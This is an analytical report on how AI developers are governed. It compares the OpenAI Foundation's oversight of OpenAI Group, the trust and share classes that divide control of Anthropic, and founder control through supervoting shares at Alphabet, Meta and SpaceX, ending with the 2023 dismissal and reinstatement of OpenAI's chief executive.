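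In September, before that lawsuit, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight. It called three potentially noncompliant, one partly met and one uncertain, and two weren't yet due. This is a fairly mild verdict from a hostile reviewer, since no commitment was marked as plainly broken. But "presumed" mostly means that outsiders can't check. For instance, nothing about the charity's meetings with the attorney general is public, so the ratings are little evidence of whether it holds them.

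One of the three doubtful commitments concerns staff. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the SSC, whose members are all part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grant-making and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Asked about safety research at the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety". The Foundation doesn't need to do safety research itself, but a committee that checks thousands of engineers surely needs some staff of its own. OpenAI Group must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so a shortage of staff would be largely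 the board's own choice.

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that other critics published a year after the agreement, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, and it accuses OpenAI of, among other things, removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times and dropped every reference to safety from the latest one. The October agreement, however, protects the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no announced change to that since the restructuring. The shorter wording in the tax filing may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't change the directors' legal duty.

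The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's safety policies. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with new laws. Not For Private Gain calls this a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) replies that the older policy remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. But as of September, OpenAI hadn't updated that policy since April 2025, so it still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

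On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation met one of its critics' main requests by announcing that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would attend the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

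Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version of the agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean somebody already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI itself said the plan was for a second director to "transition" off the Group's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not sit on both boards, and even the *Report Card* accepts that Christiano's arrival met the requirement. But by adding a newcomer, OpenAI avoided moving any of the directors who sit on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation had added two more of these shared directors in July, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince.

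### Do shared directors weaken the charity?

One argument against shared directors is that the two boards have different duties. Both must consider only the mission on safety and security, but on everything else, including a merger or the terms of a stock market listing, the Group's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests.

A difference in duties does harm only if the duties sometimes call for opposite decisions. OpenAI says that the mission and commercial success "advance together" under its structure. That may often be true, but if it always were, the Foundation wouldn't need a veto over anything. For example, if a rival with a poor safety record offered an excellent price for OpenAI, shareholders would probably want to accept, and the charity might well have to refuse.

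In that situation the Group's directors would approve the sale and the Foundation would decide whether to allow it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would be reviewing their own decision, and Kolter and Christiano couldn't outvote them. People don't often reverse a choice they have just made. Some directors also have business interests that may benefit from OpenAI's growth. According to the *Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez's and Vince's companies are customers. OpenAI describes its directors other than Altman as independent, but under the agreement the Group's board judges for itself whose outside interests could compromise them. This Foundation will therefore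 overrule OpenAI Group less often than a separate board would.

OpenAI says the Foundation and the Group share directors "to avoid fragmented governance", which is a reasonable aim. A separate charity board might meet only a few times a year and know only what management chose to tell it. Directors who attend the Group's meetings can learn of a problem early and act on it the same day in both roles. Two boards that distrusted each other could also leave a company unable to act in an emergency.

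The point about speed is fair. The point about information is weaker, since Kolter already gets the Group's information as an observer, and other directors could do the same. There is also no public sign that the directors who sat on both boards in June 2026 brought that month's warnings to the Foundation any sooner. The SSC's delay of two releases is at least as good an argument for having more directors who sit on only one board as it is for the present design, since the SSC's chair is one of the two people who do.

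The agreement does little to address divided loyalties. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their two sets of duties, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. A stronger remedy would let only the Foundation-only directors vote on the six matters that need the Foundation's approval, though two people are too few for that much responsibility. The agreements set two as a minimum, and the Foundation could move more of its directors off the Group's board without anyone's permission.

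## How a trust, the founders and shareholders divide control of Anthropic

Anthropic separates overseeing the board from serving on it, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders elect the rest through a special share. The investors who paid more than $100 billion for stock in November 2026 have almost no say in electing either group.

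### The trustees and their powers

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's purpose is to help ensure that the company responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation (PBC). This instruction is looser than the OpenAI Foundation's, because Anthropic's trustees must give some weight to shareholders' returns, while the Foundation's directors must serve only its mission.

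The trust has seats for five trustees, and four were filled in the weeks before the company went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, Lichtenberg reported.

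The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Management can therefore object to a new trustee in advance, but the notice requirement doesn't let it block the appointment. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Without this exemption, an executive couldn't sit on the committee.

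The trustees also receive notice of some of the company's plans. For example, the charter in force in early October 2026 required Anthropic to notify them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. This gives them time to act through the directors they have elected. Neither example covers releasing a model to the public.

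Trustees can advise the company, but Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. It probably can, but only through the directors it elects.

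### From a minority of seats to a majority

At first the trust could elect only a minority of the directors, and Anthropic planned to increase that number in stages. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, Zinner reported. One of those four seats needs an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval could limit the trustees to three seats they can fill freely, the same number the founders control through their shares.

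The trustees have been slow to use their right to appoint a majority of the board. In the first eight months after gaining that right, the trust had a majority for about five weeks. On 14 April the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined the software executive Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell, which gave the trust four directors. Kreps resigned in May, and by 7 October the trustees hadn't replaced him, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

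During the vacancy, Anthropic's leaders prepared to greatly increase the founders' power. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. There is no public sign that the trust's directors objected, and a full board might well have agreed. But this was a bad time for the trustees to leave a seat empty, because filling seats is their main power.

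### Five classes of share

Since the share sale, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. Two carry a claim on its profits, and the other three carry only votes.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
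| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company, which has the only share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's Class N stock carries no general votes, whereas OpenAI's Class N stock carries the power to appoint OpenAI's board. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought about $26 billion of Anthropic's Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. Some of them have leverage through their supply contracts. The stock generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers could vote, but their votes would be part of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

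The general vote decides most matters that go to shareholders and elects three of the seven directors. Class F alone is enough to win it. The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or 1.68 billion in total. That is roughly a tenth of the company. Because Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N, the founders' share of Class A is higher, probably around 15%. On that estimate, they have this much of the general vote:

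50.1% + (0.15 × 49.9%) = 57.6%

All the other Class A holders together have the remaining 42.4%.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they gave away 80% of their Class A shares and the attached votes, they would still have 3% of Class A and 51.6% of the general vote. They might keep some of the votes on donated shares, since Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

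The trust still elects four directors, and the founders could elect only three even if they owned every Class A share. The power the founders gained from the new structure came mostly from other investors. Before the sale, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders now control the vote for all three seats, so the investors can no longer choose a director themselves.

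### When founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann isn't a member, although Anthropic told a reporter that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

While all seven founders remain, four of them have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three over a board candidate. If 70% of Class A votes are for the candidate, 70% of the Class F votes are too, and the candidate wins. A deadlock among the founders is therefore the main situation in which public shareholders can decide an election, which gives the founders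 a good reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

Class F disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Class A holders would then control the three seats. KSL reported that the board would be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. An investor who bought most of the Class A stock might therefore need as many as three annual meetings to fill all three seats, and the trust would still elect the other four directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

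### Who can change or end the trust

The trust has no expiry date, but in 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and didn't publish the percentages required.

In early October 2026, Anthropic's charter had no provision for overruling the trustees. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops therefore inferred that any way of overruling the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't yet published.

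Mowshowitz reads the filing of 26 October as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The new Class E stock fits that reading. It goes only to employees who aren't co-founders and has no financial value, so there would be little reason to create it unless some decisions needed their consent. Popular AI describes Class E's votes as covering "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has moved the power to overrule the trust from stockholders in general to the people who work there.

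That would be a substantial change, but its size depends on details missing from Mowshowitz's summary: the majorities needed, and whether "overrule" means reversing one decision, narrowing the trustees' powers or abolishing the trust.

The change would better protect the trust from investors. A stockholder supermajority could in principle have consisted largely of funds that wanted faster profits, but those funds would now need the founders' support. The trust would be more exposed to management, however, unless employees were willing to vote against their own leaders. OpenAI's experience suggests they might not be, since more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees sided with Altman in 2023, enough to clear even a 90% threshold. Those employees had to threaten to quit, whereas Anthropic's staff could use a formal vote, which is much less risky for them.

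Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. KSL reported that the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock. But a public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests leaves directors wide discretion, so most of the protection would depend on who elected them. If the trust's four seats passed to the general shareholder vote, the founders could elect the entire board.

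### Removing a chief executive

In the week of the share sale, three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at Anthropic could say no when commercial interests and the mission conflict. For example, the trustees might decide that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks and want a new chief executive, but all seven founders might refuse.

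The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They have to persuade the board, where the trust's four directors could outvote the three the founders elected. All four would have to agree, because if one sided with the founders, the motion to dismiss him would fail by four votes to three. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the motion would fail on a three-three tie, even if Amodei's conflict of interest prevented him from breaking it.

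If a director refused to support dismissing Amodei as chief executive, the trustees could replace that director. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to stop this, because Class F has no vote on the trust's seats. The trustees might have trouble only with the seat that needs an additional approval. Once four directors were willing, the board could dismiss him, but he could remain a director because the founders control his seat.

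The founders' best response would be to ask employees to help them overrule the trust by a vote. The trustees might keep enough support to survive that vote if they had already found a credible successor and explained their reasons to staff. OpenAI's directors had done neither when they dismissed Altman. If the founders could organise the vote first, the trustees might lose their power before they could use it.

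The trust therefore has a stronger formal position than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The four directors can replace the chief executive without shareholder approval. But they would be acting against the wishes of the founders, who hired most of the senior staff and may be able to overrule the trust afterwards. Trustees who expected to lose a dispute with the founders would probably settle for a smaller change, such as more testing or a new safety executive.

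### Releasing a delayed model

Suppose the board has delayed a model for three months on safety grounds, the share price has fallen sharply, and shareholders want the model released.

They have no vote on the release itself. They could propose a resolution or try to replace directors, but even with the support of every Class A holder except the founders, they would have only about 42% of the general vote and would lose unless the founders helped.

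If four founders also wanted the release, Class F would join the investors, and together they would have more than 90% of the vote. They could fill three board seats, but the trust's four directors could keep the delay in place. The same would be true if the founders were deadlocked and Class F followed the public's votes. The investors could then only sell their shares or sue, and the lenient test for PBCs makes such a suit hard to win.

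Few public companies have had such strong formal protection against shareholders who want them to move faster. The protection lasts even if the founders side with those shareholders, provided the employees don't help them overrule the trust.

The trust has much less influence when executives want to release a model that the trustees are worried about, because the trustees, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can't order a halt. The trust chose both of the directors who sat on the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, which gives the trust's directors a good chance of hearing about a problem. The trustees would still need to find out in time and get four directors to vote for a delay before the release date.

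### The case against the trust and Anthropic's reply

Critics of the trust think it will be a weak check on the founders, partly because of who the trustees are. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four have backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, and experience of running institutions helps in choosing directors. But somebody has to recognise that a model is dangerous before anyone can act, and that is difficult for people who depend on the company's own account of its tests.

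Anthropic has also drawn criticism for secrecy. In October, loops called on the company to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party. A voting agreement can bind its parties to elect directors in a particular way, so outsiders couldn't rule out that the trustees had agreed to give up some of their freedom. This is only a suspicion, but a company that asks the public to rely on independent trustees can reasonably be expected to show what they have agreed to.

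The public also has less protection than at OpenAI if the trustees neglect their job. State attorneys general supervise OpenAI's charity on behalf of its beneficiaries. As Anthropic first described its trust agreement, those who could enforce it were the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Both might have strong reasons to sue trustees who were too cautious, but it is harder to see why either would sue trustees who allowed a profitable release.

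Anthropic largely decides how to measure its own commitments, so they don't fill the gap. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. That test hasn't happened in public so far. The trustees haven't openly opposed the founders, who haven't tried to overrule them.

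Anthropic's first argument for the design is that it has to raise enormous sums for computing, and shareholders who could replace the board might demand releases that its directors thought unsafe. The company also worries about AI falling into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands, which helps explain why it made a takeover so difficult. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because the company is a PBC, and Class F makes it very hard for a bidder to bypass them by buying shares.

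The founders' power has a separate justification. In the filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. They understand the technology better than the trustees, and their pledge to give away most of their wealth suggests they aren't mainly trying to get richer. These are reasons to trust seven particular people, but they give little guidance on what should happen if those people are wrong. Strong commitment to a mission can also make people slower to notice that they have stopped serving it.

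Anthropic has a better argument for letting somebody overrule the trustees. The trustees choose each other, own no shares and answer to no voters, so if they became foolish or were captured by a faction, they could keep control indefinitely without some kind of override. An override is therefore sensible, and Anthropic says that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But giving that power to founders and employees is a weakness, because the trustees most need protection when they disagree with the founders. Also requiring the consent of an independent body, such as a court, would keep the flexibility and make it harder for management to remove its own overseers.

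The trustees can improve their position without changing any rules. They can keep all four of their board seats filled, so that their majority is in place when they need it. They could also fill the fifth trustee position, which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus, with someone who has spent a career working on AI safety.

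## Companies controlled by a founder's shares: Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no charity or trust above the board, and their directors owe the ordinary duty to the company and its shareholders. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but Lévesque classifies its owner, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Founders control all three companies through shares that carry ten votes each, so whether the companies put safety ahead of profit depends heavily on what a few founders want.

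### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founder has 10*s* votes and the others have 1 − *s*, so the founder's share of the vote is:

10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

The founder has exactly half the votes when 10*s* = 1 − *s*, so owning more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%, gives the founder a majority. Some companies give founders 20 votes a share (Fortune, 2026), which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

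The formula comes close to the real figures at all three companies:

| Company | Founders | Share of voting stock | Votes by the formula | Actual votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 11.2% | 55.9% | 52.7% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 43% | About 88% | 82.3% |

The formula fits Meta almost perfectly because Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of the ten-vote shares, according to Meta (2026). Meta has about 2.54 billion shares in total, so a majority of the votes takes roughly 231 million ten-vote shares. He has 342 million and could sell nearly a third of his stake while keeping a majority.

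At Alphabet the formula gives too high a figure because other insiders also own ten-vote stock. Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes and make up 45% of its stock. These shares lower the threshold for control, since the founders need only 1/11 of the voting stock, or about 5% of all Alphabet's shares. Page and Brin together own around 11%, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the text of a shareholder proposal. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares, so it can keep issuing stock to employees without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

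Neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin controls Alphabet alone. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet (2026). If they disagreed, the holders of the other 47.3% would decide. Sundar Pichai is chief executive, and the board could dismiss him without removing a founder. Alphabet therefore has two possible checks that Meta and SpaceX lack, though they depend on Page and Brin disagreeing with each other or no longer supporting Pichai.

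### SpaceX's listing and the end of xAI's public benefit status

Before SpaceX went public, Musk held 93.6% of its ten-vote Class B shares and 12.3% of its Class A shares, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). The sale in June 2026, the largest share sale in history up to then, reduced his share of the votes by less than three percentage points. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) put his share after the sale at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that the banks had used the option in full, which brought the total raised to $85.7 billion.

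Two New York officials and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, wrote to SpaceX to seek better terms before it published its prospectus. They objected to provisions they had learned about from press reports. Every provision they criticised then appeared in the prospectus, according to Fortune. Buyers have the most leverage before a listing, when the company still needs their money, but enough of them wanted SpaceX's shares anyway.

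Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors.

xAI, the AI developer inside SpaceX, once had a public purpose in its legal form. Musk set it up in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware PBC. CNBC later found from state records that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. In February 2024, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI took over the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined business on 2 February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so its directors have no duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

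Losing benefit status probably made little practical difference to xAI, because a benefit corporation's duties are hard to enforce and Musk controlled the company in any case. The episode matters more as an example of how easily a founder-controlled company can drop the status. Shareholders can normally vote to give it up, and a founder with enough votes can decide the outcome alone.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

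DeepMind's founders spent years trying to shield their laboratory from this kind of control. Google bought the London company in 2014 and promised it an ethics board. The founders later sought a separate legal structure, similar to those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. In 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the talks had ended without a deal, The Wall Street Journal reported.

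Google owned all of DeepMind, so the laboratory could not become independent without Google's consent, and Google had little reason to agree. It had bought DeepMind and covered its losses, which were about £477 million in 2019 alone. DeepMind also relied on Google for computing. Independence would have left Google funding research that it could no longer direct, just as AI was becoming central to its products. Google instead assigned ethical review to a panel made up mostly of its own executives. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

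DeepMind's founders had no legal right to support their request for independence from Google. Two attorneys general could hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, but DeepMind had been an ordinary company, so no public official had standing in the talks. The founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell to Google, but by the time they asked for independence, they could only threaten to leave.

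### Selling, suing and filing proposals

Outside shareholders who dislike a founder's decisions can sell, although funds that track a stock index can't easily do so. Selling lowers the share price, which reduces the founder's wealth and makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock, but it doesn't move any votes to people who disagree with the founder. In August 2026 SpaceX's shares were trading more than 50% below their peak, according to the broker XTB (2026), and Musk's control of the company was as strong as before.

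Shareholders can also sue, but Meta tells investors that its charter may discourage lawsuits. The charter limits the damages that directors and officers can owe, and the company covers many of their legal costs. SpaceX's shareholders may face an extra hurdle, because Texas lets listed companies require a stake of up to 3% to bring a derivative suit. At the offer price of $135, a 3% stake in SpaceX would have cost about $55 billion.

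Lawsuits are most likely to succeed when a founder is on both sides of a deal. When SpaceX bought xAI, for example, Musk controlled both companies. The business judgment rule makes a reckless product launch much harder to challenge.

The third option is to file a proposal for the annual meeting. Most proposals are only requests, so a board can lawfully ignore one that wins. At Meta's meeting in May 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, proposed a yearly report on the unethical or improper use of outside data in the company's AI, covering risks to public welfare and to Meta's finances. The proposal got 504 million votes for and 4.45 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A similar proposal from the same group at Alphabet in June got 1.5 billion votes for and 10.8 billion against.

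Those totals include the founders' votes. To estimate the results without them, the newsletter article *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the side the board had recommended. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) makes a similar estimate by leaving out all of Alphabet's shares that carry ten votes each.

| Proposal | Company | Official support | Estimated support without those votes |
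| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Data protection review of AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Equal votes for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Equal votes for every share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Neither company publishes how each class of share voted, but the estimates for the AI proposals are fairly reliable. Zuckerberg can't have supported the data report, because he has almost seven times as many votes as it received. Page and Brin can't have supported Alphabet's version either, because each has more than twice as many votes as it received. The Alphabet estimates are a little less certain, since they assume that every other holder of ten-vote stock also sided with the board.

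On these estimates, all four AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most outside investors also voted no. Some of those investors may have disliked a proposal's wording or the group behind it, and they could oppose a report without opposing safety. Still, the results are weak support for the idea that ordinary shareholders would make these companies more careful with AI if they had enough votes.

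The founders' votes decided the proposals for equal voting. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want to end the founders' extra votes, yet they also vote to re-elect the founders. Zuckerberg received about 79% of the votes he didn't control, and Page and Brin each received more than 93% on the same basis. Investors seem content with the people in charge but unhappy that they couldn't replace them. At Meta, they couldn't remove even an ordinary director, John Elkann, who had attended at least 70% of meetings but fewer than the usual 75%. He kept his seat with only about 45% of the votes from shareholders other than Zuckerberg.

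Shareholder proposals can have some effect without passing. One at Alphabet asked the company to add AI oversight to the charter of its board's audit committee. Alphabet opposed it, pointing to the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. Shareholder pressure may have encouraged that step, although Alphabet does not mention AI when it summarises the committee's job, listing only legal, policy, reputational and operational risks.

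The founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. US rules let a company exclude a proposal for a time if it received less than 5% of the vote when shareholders last voted on it. The audit committee proposal received 3.7%, but would have received an estimated 11.5% without the shares that carry ten votes each.

Some investors would settle for better information. The Illinois treasurer asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class, which would be "modest and administratively feasible" according to material published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. The proposal got 20.1% of the vote, or an estimated 64.7% excluding Zuckerberg's votes. Publishing the split would cost Meta almost nothing, and shareholders would no longer have to work it out themselves.

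### Is founder control good for safety?

Defenders of supervoting shares say the extra votes let leaders plan for the long term "without chasing each quarter's share price", in the words of The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. That could help a cautious developer. If Zuckerberg held back a model for three months and the delay cost Meta $5 billion, investors could sell their shares but couldn't replace him with someone who would release it. At a company whose shares carry equal votes, a chief executive who made the same choice might lose the job.

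Some evidence suggests that founder control is good for investors. Technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to Jay Ritter's figures in Lichtenberg. But the founders' extra votes may not be the cause. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand those votes, and their companies might have done well under any voting rules. Share prices also leave out most of the harm a product does to other people, so they can't show whether founder control makes AI safer.

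The main objection is that the same votes protect a founder who takes too many risks. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, and its founders could support that, or a rushed release, without worrying about a shareholder revolt. If Meta's directors tried to stop Zuckerberg from releasing a dangerous model, he could vote them out. SpaceX's directors have even less power, because only the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive. Nobody inside either company can overrule its founder, though regulators and courts could still intervene.

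Musk has made a good case for limiting his own voting power. In 2024, when he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, he wrote that this would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX.

Founder control therefore makes a company's caution depend on one or two people. Over several decades that is a poor bet for the public, because founders age, change their minds and face new rivals. The business judgment rule already protects a cautious founder, so the extra votes add job security more than legal freedom. They add much more for a reckless founder, whom other shareholders could otherwise remove. Equal votes would let shareholders replace a founder whose mistakes had become obvious, though the results on AI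 proposals suggest they wouldn't put anyone in charge of the public's interest.

A time limit on unequal votes would keep some of their benefit. The Alphabet proposal would phase them out within seven years, or another period the board could justify, giving the founders time to finish long projects. Anthropic's founder share has a different kind of limit and lapses once too few founders remain. But at a company that is already public, the founders would have to vote for a limit themselves, and those at Alphabet and Meta have shown no sign of wanting to.

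## The power of employees, investors and computing suppliers

Staff, investors and computing suppliers can withhold the labor, money and computing power an AI developer needs, which sometimes gives them more control than a seat on its board would. Supervoting shares can stop outsiders from replacing a founder, but they can't make engineers stay or a cloud provider deliver chips. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, then agreed to reinstate him within days after most employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, the company's main investor and cloud provider.

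### Five days at OpenAI

On the morning of 17 November, OpenAI's charity had six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Only the directors could elect or remove one another, and the charity fully controlled the subsidiary that ran the business, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. All investors had received a written warning that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

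At noon the other directors, except Brockman, told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital.

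Staff also had money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering revaluing OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company fail. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible reading of a charity director's duty, but a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

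On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The board told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted doing so.

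The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive but didn't regain his board seat until March 2024. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave this up because of antitrust concerns.

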